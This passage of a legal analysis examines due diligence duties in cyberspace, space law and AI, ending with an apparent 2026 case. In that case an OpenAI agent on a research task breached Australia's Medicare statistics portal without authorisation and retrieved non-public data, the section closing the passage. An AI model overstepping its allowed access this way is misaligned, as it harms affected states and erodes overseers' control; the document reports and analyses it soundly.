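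Foster, by contrast, sees a sign that due diligence is becoming a general standard that courts read into many kinds of rule. In its analysis of the Paris Agreement, the ICJ directly implied that due diligence is the standard for *any* obligation of conduct, which she regards as new. Earlier decisions had left room for a range of standards. If later judgments follow the ICJ's analysis, a party will not need to prove a separate due diligence rule for each subject, but it will still need to identify an obligation of conduct to which the standard applies.

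The history suggests that control, foreseeability and reasonable care should be the easiest parts to apply outside environmental law, because they were already present in nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the treatment of foreigners. The impact assessment, the threshold of significant harm and the procedure for notifying neighbours came later, out of practice with rivers, factories and dams. A lawyer who wants to use them elsewhere has to show that states accept them there too. The 2001 articles are an especially awkward model for harm to data, because they cover only harm that arises through physical consequences.

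The damaged hospital's state therefore needs only the older core of the due diligence test to complain about the ignored warning. Its argument would be much weaker if it complained only that the government had not ordered an impact assessment before the agent's release.

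## Due diligence in cyber operations

Governments have already tried to apply the older core of due diligence to harm done through computers. A few treaties deal with cybercrime, but none sets general rules for how states behave in cyberspace, so a duty to stop harmful operations has to come from custom or general principles. Since 2015, states have agreed several times on the wording of such a duty, but never that it is law.

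### The UN norm

In 2013 a UN group of government experts on the security of information and communications technology (ICT) became the first such group to accept that international law applies to states' use of ICT. In 2015 the next group drew up eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Under norm 13(c), a state "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts that involve ICT. The General Assembly then called on all UN members, by consensus, to be guided by the group's report.

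UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces the norm to the principle of due diligence, and the norm's wording is close to the *Corfu Channel* formula. But the experts wrote "should", probably deliberately. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), an article that draws on a roundtable at the think tank Chatham House, points to another passage in the 2015 report, where the experts wrote that states "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts but only "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts.

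The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by experts from 25 states, explains how a government can follow the norm. A government that is aware, or is notified in good faith, that a wrongful operation is coming from or passing through its territory should take reasonable steps within its capacity to investigate and end the operation. It may ask other states or private companies for help. The state under attack should send a notice, and the recipient should acknowledge it. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting its allegations.

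The experts did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks. They added that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because it came from that state's territory.

The reference to passing through a territory widens the norm considerably. A gang in one country can attack a hospital in a second country through rented servers in a third, whose government may not know of the attack until it receives the notice.

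The phrase "internationally wrongful acts" is harder to interpret. South Africa's delegate explained in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) that a cyber operation is internationally wrongful when it breaches a state's obligations and is legally attributable to that state. A gang working for itself commits a crime but does not normally breach international law, so the norm, read literally, would not cover it. The experts can hardly have meant that, because their explanation mentions non-state actors. France's neater solution is to ask whether the operation would have violated the victim state's sovereignty if the host state had carried it out itself.

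### The Tallinn Manual's binding version

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 presented a similar duty as existing law two years after the experts agreed on the norm. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its control, to be used for operations that "affect the rights of, and produce serious adverse consequences for, other States". Rule 7 requires reasonable measures to end such operations. Most of this requires little more of governments than the norm does, and the Manual also rejects a duty to monitor networks.

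The main difference between a voluntary norm and a legal rule is what happens when a government does nothing. Ignoring a norm may damage the state's reputation, but breaking a legal rule makes it responsible to the victim state, which may then be entitled to take *countermeasures*, acts that are normally unlawful but that a state may use to make another state comply.

Kenny (2023), a researcher at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, argues that Rule 6 is a proposal for new law. Like Neil McDonald, he ties due diligence to more specific rules, and he objects that the Manual identifies none for cyber operations. The Manual relies mainly on the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which he reads as a case about ships' right to pass through coastal waters. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* adds that Albania had conceded the principle, so the judges never heard argument on it.

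Kenny also relies on how states have behaved. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, acknowledged in 2015 that states were resisting a binding duty, and Kenny sees no significant change in their positions before the Manual appeared. He also knows of no state that has defended its networks because it thought due diligence legally required it to. This is his best evidence, because state practice becomes customary law only if states believe the law requires it.

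His argument from the UN reports is weaker. He thinks states settled that no binding duty exists when they called the norm voluntary. But the experts wrote in 2021 that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". Under norm 13(f) on the same list, for example, states "should not" damage critical infrastructure through ICT activity contrary to their obligations under international law. That conduct is unlawful by definition, so the word "should" cannot prove that no binding duty exists.

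Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, takes the opposite view from Kenny. He treats harm prevention as a general customary rule with due diligence as its standard, so cyberspace would not need a separate rule. They disagree partly about where to look for evidence. There is little state practice to support a rule specific to cyberspace, but anyone relying on the general rule must show that it extends beyond the environmental and maritime cases in which it developed.

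### Which states call it law

By mid-2023, more than 25 states had described due diligence in cyberspace as binding. They included France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Japan and Costa Rica. Most of those that cited a precedent cited *Corfu Channel*. Only Costa Rica and Norway referred to the principle of transboundary harm from environmental law.

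The sceptical governments do not all deny the same thing, judging by the statements collected in *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*.

| State | Position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | "There is no obligation of due diligence when it comes to cybersecurity" | Duties in other fields |
| Israel | Due diligence is not a binding rule in the cyber context "at this point in time" | A rule that forms later |
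| New Zealand | "Not yet convinced" that a cyber-specific duty exists | A later rule, but one that requires actual knowledge |
| United Kingdom | Too little practice for a specific customary rule on cyberspace | A general rule that covers cyberspace too |
| United States | Too little practice and legal belief for a general obligation | More specific duties |
| Canada | Undecided, but calls the principle an "expectation" | Either answer |

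The American statement is the broadest in one respect, because it rejects a general obligation, not just one for cyberspace. The British argument concerns a specific rule, so it does not rebut Kreuzer's case for a general one. The United States has also said that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. It presents this as policy, although the wording sounds like a legal duty.

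Supporters of a binding duty want victims to have a remedy when nobody can prove who was behind an attack. Japan argues that a victim could then hold the state of origin responsible for failing to act, even without attributing the operation to any state. France and Switzerland also see a breach of the duty as a possible basis for countermeasures. A government whose hospitals are under attack from abroad would be considerably better off with such a duty than with a nonbinding norm that the other side may ignore.

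Opponents worry that states would face countermeasures for breaking a rule whose content is unsettled. If two governments disagreed about whether there was a breach, each could regard the other's response as unlawful, and the dispute could escalate. Governments also have a less public reason for caution because, as Schmitt observed, states that accept tighter rules on cyber operations limit their own freedom to conduct them.

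Two regional organisations have since published common positions on international law in cyberspace. The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted its position in January 2024, and the EU issued a declaration later that year. In July 2026 the EU's delegate told the UN that more than 100 states had published positions, alone or collectively. The delegate listed due diligence among the "fundamental principles and rules of international law" that states need to respect in cyberspace.

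The EU's wording suggests that it regards due diligence as part of the law, but leaves open whether it is a principle or a separate rule. The positions of the 100 states cover many other subjects, so not all of these states can be counted as supporters of a binding duty. Within the African Union, South Africa's delegate said in July 2026 that a state must act once someone notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory. Egypt has linked the duty to what each state is able to do.

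### The American demand after Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, criminals attacked the American oil pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which blocks access to a victim's files or systems until the victim pays. The FBI identified the attackers as a hacking group called DarkSide. On 10 May, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was responsible. But he said there was evidence that the group was based in Russia, and that the Russian authorities therefore "have some responsibility to deal with this".

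This was a political demand, not a legal claim. "Responsibility" has a technical meaning in international law, but Biden did not accuse Russia of breaking any rule. A claim based on a general duty of due diligence would also have contradicted the American government's legal position.

The UN norms supported the demand but did not make it a legal claim. Norm 13(h) fits the case better than norm 13(c) because it does not depend on an internationally wrongful act. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity from their territory against another state's critical infrastructure. An oil pipeline is clearly critical infrastructure. But norm 13(h) is voluntary too, so ignoring a request would not by itself have entitled the United States to take countermeasures.

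If Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual were law, the United States would have had a stronger argument, but it would still have had to show that Russia knew or should have known about the group's operation, and that the attack had serious consequences. Russia would then have had to take reasonable measures against any operation still under way. A detailed notice from Washington would have settled much of the argument about Russia's knowledge. If Russia had investigated promptly and failed to find the hackers, it might still have met its duty.

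Russia would probably have contested the rule as well as the facts. In *International law*, a chapter in a UNIDIR study of the UN talks, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) record Russia's view that states can be held accountable for unlawful cyber conduct only through a new treaty. They also report that Russia insists on technical evidence before anyone blames a state.

The episode is poor evidence for a customary rule. A powerful state expected another to act against criminals on its territory, as it would if it believed in the duty. But the same state had declined to describe the duty as law, and its president did not do so when his own country was the victim. The reasoning about restraint in the *Lotus* case also applies to demands, which help to create custom only if states make them because they believe the law supports them.

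### From the working group to a permanent body

The expert groups were small, so the UN also set up working groups open to every member state. The first finished in March 2021 without agreeing on any wording on due diligence, even as a voluntary norm, and its chair moved the subject to a separate summary of views. The second ran from 2021 to 2025. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that France, Japan, Thailand, Denmark and Czechia described due diligence as an obligation, while Britain wanted to discuss it alongside the voluntary norms.

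The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which states adopted by consensus on 11 July, did not resolve the disagreement. In it, states repeated norm 13(c) and welcomed more discussion of it. The section on international law records only that they expressed views on due diligence, among other topics, "without prejudice to their positions". Delegates passed the legal questions to the group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

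A wider dispute over whether a new treaty is needed also hindered agreement. Russia, Iran, Cuba and others argued that existing law leaves gaps that only a binding agreement can fill. Many Western governments answered that the law is sufficient and that states only need to work out how it applies. That answer is less convincing on due diligence, because the governments that give it disagree about whether existing law contains this duty.

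The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states from all regions, proposed five legal subjects for structured discussion, one of them state responsibility and due diligence. Canada joined this group despite its undecided position, but the United States, Britain and Israel did not. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) records that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements. The Pacific Islands Forum warned against moving towards new obligations before smaller states had the legal expertise to take part.

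A quick settlement is unlikely. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the new body decides by consensus, so any state can block a text, and that it lacks the deadline that forced its predecessor to compromise. Smaller thematic groups may make more progress on practical matters. Their first meetings run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

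### Knowledge, harm and conduct

UNIDIR lists four questions that states have left open: the legal status of due diligence, the knowledge it requires, the level of harm that triggers it and the conduct it demands. If states agreed only on legal status, a government still would not know what to do when it received a notice. The other three questions also matter to states that accept only the voluntary norm.

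**Knowledge.** New Zealand would limit any binding duty to operations a state actually knows about. The Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland would also include operations it should have known about, as would the Tallinn experts. Actual knowledge is the clearer test, especially if the victim has sent a notice, but it has the same drawback as in the dam case. The wider test lets a victim rely on objective evidence, such as public reports about a gang, without having to prove what officials knew.

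Both tests are difficult to apply to intelligence agencies. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* describes a leaked tool that the US National Security Agency used to look for traces of known hacking groups. A government that finds such a group may stay silent because acting would reveal how it found out, and the article suggests that states do this often. Under a binding duty, the states with the best surveillance would be accountable for more because they know more, which may help to explain why some of them resist it.

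Norm 13(c) sets no threshold of harm beyond the wrongfulness of the act. Japan and Romania refer to "serious adverse consequences", the wording that the Tallinn experts borrowed from environmental law. Some of those experts preferred a lower threshold, such as "significant" or "substantial" harm. Environmental law offers little help with non-physical harm, such as lost data or stolen money. Kreuzer would count such harm and also add up small losses. If a gang stole €200 from each of 100,000 people abroad, a government could ignore it if each theft were assessed separately, but would have to stop it if the losses were added up to €20 million.

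The narrowest version of the due diligence duty requires a state only to take reasonable measures against an operation that is under way. Some scholars argue for continuing vigilance, which would include criminal laws against hacking, a national emergency response team and perhaps some monitoring of networks. A basic response team need not cost much, since it could consist of a few officials whose contact details other governments have. The UN has run a global directory of such contacts since May 2024. Monitoring is much more controversial, because an authoritarian government could use the duty as an excuse to spy on its citizens.

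The narrow version is easier for states to accept, but it suits slow operations better than fast ones. If an attack is over before a government has read the notice, a duty to stop it mostly protects the next victim. EU Cyber Direct expects AI to make this worse by speeding up intrusions and adding forms of autonomy that are hard to fit under norms written for human-directed conduct. This is a good reason to require some preparation, such as suitable laws and an office that answers requests at night. It is less of a reason to require general monitoring, which the UN experts expressly said they did not expect.

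## General duties in space law

In outer space, unlike cyberspace, states agreed on broad legal duties before there was much industry to regulate. On 13 December 1963, six years after the first satellite, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted nine principles for the exploration and use of space. Governments carried out almost every launch at the time. The Soviet Union wanted space activities to remain governmental, while the United States wanted to allow companies to take part. Under their compromise, companies could operate in space only with a state's "authorization and continuing supervision", and states would bear international responsibility for the companies' activities.

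### Bin Cheng and instant custom

Like the UN's 2024 AI resolutions, the 1963 declaration was not binding by itself. In 1965 the London law professor Bin Cheng asked whether the UN's space resolutions might nevertheless be "instant" customary law. He concluded that they were not binding, as Mejía-Lemos (2015) points out in *Some considerations regarding “‘Instant’ International Customary Law”, fifty years later*, though people sometimes remember his answer as yes.

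Cheng argued that custom can form at once because, in his view, it consists only of states' acceptance of a rule as law. He held that a resolution can be evidence of that acceptance, but he did not think the space resolutions proved such acceptance. He expected the ban on claiming the Moon and planets to become custom only in time, if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it.

Mejía-Lemos finds that Cheng's theory does not match how custom forms in practice. The ICJ held in 1969 that custom can form in a short period, but only if states' practice is extensive and virtually uniform. The freedom to fly satellites over other countries fits that test better than the declaration does, because early satellites crossed dozens of borders and governments did not object. *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law* (Lee and Freeland, 2003) describes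 the effect of the declarations as still "somewhat controversial".

Even on Cheng's theory, governments that call their AI commitments voluntary are not creating custom.

### Three duties in the 1967 treaty

The debate about custom became much less important when states turned the declaration into the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October, less than four years after the declaration. More than 110 states have joined, including the main space powers. The texts collected by the United Nations (2002) show that the negotiators changed little of the declaration.

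| Duty | 1963 | 1967 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for private activity | Paragraph 5 | Article VI | "The State concerned" became "the appropriate State Party" |
| Liability for damage | Paragraph 8 | Article VII | States owe it to other parties, not to every foreign state |
| Due regard and consultation | Paragraph 6 | Article IX | Negotiators added a duty to avoid harmful contamination |

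Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state directly responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of companies, as McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* explains. This reverses the usual rule that a state is not responsible for what its companies do. The state must also authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities in space.

Lawyers disagree about how far states are responsible for private space activity. On the traditional reading, described in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds*, the law treats such activity much like a government's own. Samuel White, a researcher in Singapore, also favours a broad reading and regards authorisation and supervision as the least a state must do. In the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), he acknowledges that the experts behind the Woomera Manual,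 a restatement of the law on military space operations, are more cautious.

Suppose a company hides a container of bacteria on a lander bound for Mars, in breach of its licence. On the traditional reading of Article VI, the company's home state has itself broken the treaty's rule on contamination. If the article requires the state only to authorise and supervise the company, the state has broken the treaty only if it supervised badly. That standard is close to ordinary due diligence.

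**Article VII** makes a "launching state" liable for damage that its space object causes to another party or its people and companies. The term covers a state that launches an object, procures the launch, or has territory or a facility used for it. A single satellite can therefore have three launching states, and under a later convention the victim may claim the whole sum from any of them without working out which one made the mistake.

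**Article IX** is the vaguest of the three. States must act with "due regard" to the interests of other parties. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals would cause potentially harmful interference with other parties' peaceful activities, it must consult them before going ahead. A state that fears interference from others may ask for consultations. But the treaty does not define harmful interference or require the parties to reach agreement, and the state planning the activity first judges whether to consult.

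### Absolute liability on Earth and fault in orbit

The Liability Convention of 1972 supplied detail that Article VII lacked. It covers death, injury and property damage, and has different rules for harm on Earth and harm in space.

A launching state is *absolutely liable* for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, which means it must pay even if it took every possible care. Under a due diligence standard, by contrast, a state would not have to pay if a well-inspected dam burst. The main defence is that the claimant state or the people it represents caused the damage on purpose or through gross negligence. The launching state loses this defence if its activity violated international law.

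When one state's satellite damages another's in orbit, the first state is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for. The distinction makes sense because both satellite operators chose to take part in space flight, unlike a farmer hit by a falling rocket. But the convention does not define fault. In 2009 a defunct Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided with Iridium 33, a working American one, and neither government brought a claim under the convention.

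Automation makes fault harder to judge. *Space AI* (2025) notes that the law does not clarify how to assess fault when an accident results from a model's error or from conditions unlike those it was trained on. A court could examine how carefully the operator tested the system, but no treaty sets a standard for testing. Fault would not matter for damage on Earth, because the victim needs to prove only that the space object caused the damage.

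The convention's procedure is weaker than its rule on liability. A state presents its claim through diplomatic channels, and if talks do not settle it within a year, either side can require the creation of a three-member commission. The commission's decision binds the parties only if they have agreed to be bound. Otherwise, they need only consider it in good faith.

### Cosmos 954

The first such claim between states arose from Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. The Soviet Union launched it on 18 September 1977, and within weeks it was behaving abnormally. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given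 no warning and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some at lethal levels.

Canadian forces and nuclear officials searched for the debris until October, with a break for the spring thaw. Canada claimed compensation for less than half of the operation's cost.

| Phase of the operation in 1978 | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
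|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Both phases | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada left out of its claim the cost of staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It also left out the cost of American help, about $3 million. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed on 2 April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about 50% of the claim and 21% of Canada's total costs. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

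The convention made Canada's case much easier because Canada had to show only that the debris was Soviet, which Soviet officials admitted, and not that Soviet engineers had been careless. Whether there had been any "damage" was a harder question, because the debris fell mostly on remote land and Canada was claiming the cost of finding and removing it. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the harm.

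Canada also relied on general principles of law, in case the treaty was not enough. Citing Article 38 of the ICJ's statute, it claimed that absolute liability for highly dangerous activities had become such a principle. It also claimed that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by entering Canada's airspace. Schwartz and Berlin consider the argument about mere entry extremely weak. They add that the Soviet Union could have answered that the convention replaced the general law between the two states. No tribunal ruled on either argument, so the payment is a useful precedent for claims under the treaty but gives little evidence of whether a state could win such a case without one.

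### Debris and weapons tests

Most debris stays in orbit, where the law is much less demanding. The Outer Space Treaty does not mention debris. In 2019 the UN's space committee unanimously adopted 21 guidelines for keeping space usable over the long term. Under them, states should share orbital data and contact details, and check for possible collisions throughout controlled flight. The guidelines are voluntary, so they could at most help show what "due regard" requires.

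Weapons tests are a harder case for the law. In 2007 China destroyed one of its weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. A Russian test in November 2021 created more than 1,500, and the crew of the International Space Station took shelter. Both governments had reason to expect interference with other states' activities, which triggers consultation under Article IX, but neither consulted the states at risk beforehand, and nobody took either government to court.

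In December 2022 the General Assembly called on states to commit not to carry out destructive tests of this type. The non-binding resolution passed by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia, the main states whose behaviour it was meant to change, voted against it.

### China's complaint about Starlink

Article VI had a clearer effect in a dispute about SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink internet satellites. China told the UN in a note dated 3 December 2021 that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites (reproduced in Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions*, 2021). In the second case, on 21 October, China said the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and its "manoeuvre strategy was unknown". China described the encounters as a danger to its astronauts and reminded other states that Article VI makes governments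 responsible for private activity.

In its reply, the United Nations' *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022), the United States said that its military had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, so no emergency warning was necessary. It also said that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact before complaining to the UN. It did not deny responsibility for SpaceX on the ground that the company was private. According to Space Daily's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022), a Chinese spokesman responded that China had sent several emails without getting an answer, and that the United States could not set the threshold for an emergency by itself.

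The two governments had no agreed threshold. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) cites the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, who calculated that the October satellite would have passed within a kilometre of the station. NASA monitors a box of about 4 by 50 by 50 kilometres around the International Space Station, and a pass that close would have been well inside a box of that size. But NASA's box is a guideline for the International Space Station only, and other analysts had not verified McDowell's figure.

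SpaceX had told American regulators that August that Starlink satellites can assess collision risks and plan their own manoeuvres, with humans only overseeing them. It is not publicly known whether this system contributed to either encounter. Automation makes little difference to which government is responsible under Article VI, because the activity is American whether a person or a program steers the satellite. But it matters a great deal for safety, because other operators cannot plan around a satellite whose next move they cannot predict. In February 2022 China began publishing its station's orbital data daily, which was probably more useful than further argument about "due regard".

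### The first American debris fine

Governments can make these duties more precise through the licences they issue. In 2012 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a plan by the television company DISH to retire its satellite EchoStar-7 at least 300 kilometres above its working orbit. Ten years later DISH found that the satellite was almost out of fuel, and left it only about 122 kilometres above that orbit. The FCC (2023) announced on 2 October 2023 that DISH had admitted liability and would pay $150,000, in the regulator's first enforcement action over space debris.

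The fine was small for a satellite operator, and it punished a breach of American law, not of the treaty, but it shows how "continuing supervision" can work. The regulator only had to compare the 122 km the satellite reached with the 300 km required. It did not have to prove that the satellite had hit anything or decide how much debris is too much. The United States later presented the case to the UN's space-law subcommittee, and the UN's space office, UNOOSA, published the slides.

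However, each government writes its own licences, so a lenient regulator could approve a 100-kilometre plan. Other states would again have only Article IX to rely on.

### Planetary protection

Precaution has worked better for other planets than for Earth's orbits. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore in a way that avoids "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies and harmful changes on Earth from material brought back. Nobody knows whether Mars has ever had life. If microbes from Earth spread there, scientists might never find out, and nobody could remove the microbes. States therefore agreed to take precautions before anyone had shown that the danger was real.

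The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, turned this duty into a detailed policy. The precautions depend on the destination. A mission to a body with little relevance to the origin of life needs few, while a lander on Mars may generally carry no more than 300,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores. NASA baked its two Viking landers at more than 110°C for over a day before launching them to Mars in 1975. In 2003 it steered its Galileo probe into Jupiter so that the probe could not later crash into Europa, a moon that may have an ocean under its ice.

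COSPAR's policy is not binding, but space agencies have mostly followed it. They had good reason to, since few organisations could reach another planet, the limits were measurable, and the scientists who planned the missions had the most to lose from contamination.

Private missions weaken those conditions. An Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in April 2019 was carrying thousands of dormant tardigrades, microscopic animals that an American foundation had added to its cargo. The public found out four months later. The tardigrades probably did no harm, since nothing can grow on the Moon's surface, but the case shows that a careful policy is of little use if a supervisor doesn't know what is on board.

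### An Article VI for AI

These rules already cover an AI system on a spacecraft. If a company's AI steers a satellite into a foreign one, the company's home state is responsible because the operation is a national activity in space, and the launching states may have to pay compensation. If the same company's AI agent, running in a data centre, damages a foreign hospital, no comparable treaty applies, and the injured state must rely on the general duty of due diligence.

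Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the debate on AI liability, including proposals for strict liability, has stayed mainly within national legal systems. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. The Liability Convention avoids part of this problem by making all launching states jointly liable.

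White proposes copying the space rules for cyber operations. States would be responsible for harmful operations from their territory, whether officials or private individuals carried them out, and victims would no longer need to rely on due diligence. In the hospital's case, it would then not matter whether the developer had warned its government a month earlier. But White also writes that the test should include whether the state made "real efforts to prevent" the activity. That would bring back due diligence, so a state that had made such efforts might still escape responsibility.

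Other proposals borrow less from Article VI. Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* reports that Verity Harding, a DeepMind researcher and Cambridge fellow, presented the treaty as a roadmap for international rules on AI. A draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would require each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of artificial superintelligence within its jurisdiction. This would ban one type of AI, whereas Article VI lets companies operate and makes their governments responsible for what they do.

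Copying Article VI for AI would raise two problems. Making a state answer for a company's act does not make the act unlawful, so the injured state would still need a rule that the act broke, or a separate liability treaty. Negotiators would also have to decide which state is the "appropriate" one. It is easy to see who launched a rocket and from where, but an AI agent may come from a developer in one country, run on servers in a second and follow a user's instructions from a third.

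Governments would also take on more risk by accepting responsibility for AI companies now than they did for space companies in 1967, when most of those companies did not exist yet. Large AI companies already operate worldwide. Even for space, the Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) describes new treaties as politically unrealistic and finds that custom has not produced a coherent set of binding norms.

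Authorisation and continuing supervision would probably be the easiest part of Article VI to apply to AI. A government could license its AI developers and check on them, as the American regulator did with DISH, without agreeing to pay for every accident.

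## What due diligence would require of a state that hosts AI developers

Since no AI treaty has an equivalent of the Outer Space Treaty's Article VI, a country harmed by a foreign company's AI agent must argue that the company's home state was careless. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 is a useful test of this argument because OpenAI has admitted the main facts, and its home state, the United States, has the power and expertise to supervise it. But the harm was small, which makes Australia's claim harder to make.

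### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent used an internal model, still in training, without the safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent gained unauthorised access to Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

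The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not obtained any personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached at least four Australian government websites, including this one.

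OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after its staff had found it, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September, after telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

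### Which duty covers a private company's agent

The UN's cyber norm 13(c), which looks like the obvious starting point, is voluntary and covers only internationally wrongful acts, which must be attributable to a state. OpenAI is a private company that was training its own model, and nothing suggests that it was acting for the American government. Read literally, the norm does not cover the breach, however careless OpenAI or its government may have been.

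Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that states already owe due diligence for AI because most international obligations apply whatever the technology. They treat due diligence as a standard of care within a "patchwork" of protective duties, and they think lawyers should focus on what each duty requires more than on its label. Two of these duties, the *Corfu Channel* duty and the no-harm rule, apply generally, and neither requires the harmful act to be the act of a state.

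| | UN norm 13(c) | *Corfu Channel* duty | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Internationally wrongful acts | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Harm across borders, even from lawful activities |
| Can a private act trigger it? | No, on a literal reading | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum harm | None stated | None stated | "Significant" |
| Knowledge | The state knows of the use | The state knew or should have known of the act | A recognisable risk may be enough |
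| Australia's main difficulty | OpenAI is not a state | Naming the right that the agent infringed | The harm was minor and not physical |

Under the *Corfu Channel* duty, Australia need not prove significant harm, but it must still identify a right that was infringed. A private company does not normally owe Australia any duty under international law, so it is unclear how the company's agent could infringe one of Australia's rights. One way round this is France's approach to cyber operations, under which the question would be whether an American government agency would have violated Australia's sovereignty by entering the portal. Some governments would say yes because the server belonged to a state, while others would require damage or a loss of function.

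Coco and Dias also find due diligence duties in human rights law and the law of war. These duties add little here, since the agent obtained no personal data and there was no war.

In *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the Partnership on AI, Dias extended the argument to AI agents. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include AI companies. On this view, international law "arguably" requires a state to take care when it allows companies to develop and deploy agents on its territory, whether the danger is a malfunction or misuse. The duty would protect private companies and individuals abroad as well as foreign governments. The Trail smelter case is a precedent for protecting private parties, since the United States brought that claim over fumes that damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Extending the duty from physical damage to copied data would be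 a bigger step.

### Applying the test to the June breach

Control is the easiest element to establish. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and American authorities can investigate, regulate and punish it. OpenAI also built and ran the agent and gave it its task. The United States would have jurisdiction over the company even if some of the servers were abroad.

Knowledge is much harder to prove. In the example of the damaged hospital, the developer had warned its government a month earlier. There is no public evidence that American officials had a similar warning before 19 June, and OpenAI says that it did not know of the breach until August. Australia would therefore have to show that the United States should have known.

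Coco and Dias would make it fairly easy to establish that a state knew of a harm. They point out that AI systems are known to fail in situations they were not trained for, so a state may be taken to know of any harm that results from using them in those situations. That seems too broad. Every government knows that AI can fail, so the knowledge requirement would nearly always be met and would not distinguish careless governments from careful ones. In *Corfu Channel*, by contrast, the judges had evidence that Albania was watching the waters where the mines were laid.

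Their argument works better under the no-harm rule. Under the ILC's commentary on its 2001 articles, a state should keep up with technological and scientific developments, and new knowledge that reveals a risk can trigger the duty. Officials would have had to recognise the specific risk that an agent with internet access and few safeguards might break into foreign systems while pursuing an innocent task, not just that AI may fail. Dias had already described how errors by agents that write and run code could cross borders, but a general warning by a legal scholar is weak evidence of what a government ought to have known. Australia's case on knowledge is therefore arguable at best for June.

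It is even weaker on the seriousness of the harm. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the incident "relatively minor", though he and Albanese also called it unacceptable. Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, which took time and probably cost money. But the ILC's threshold of "significant" harm requires a real detrimental effect on, for example, health, industry or property. Canada recovered part of the cost of its search for Cosmos 954, but it had a liability treaty to rely on, and the satellite had left radioactive debris on its territory.

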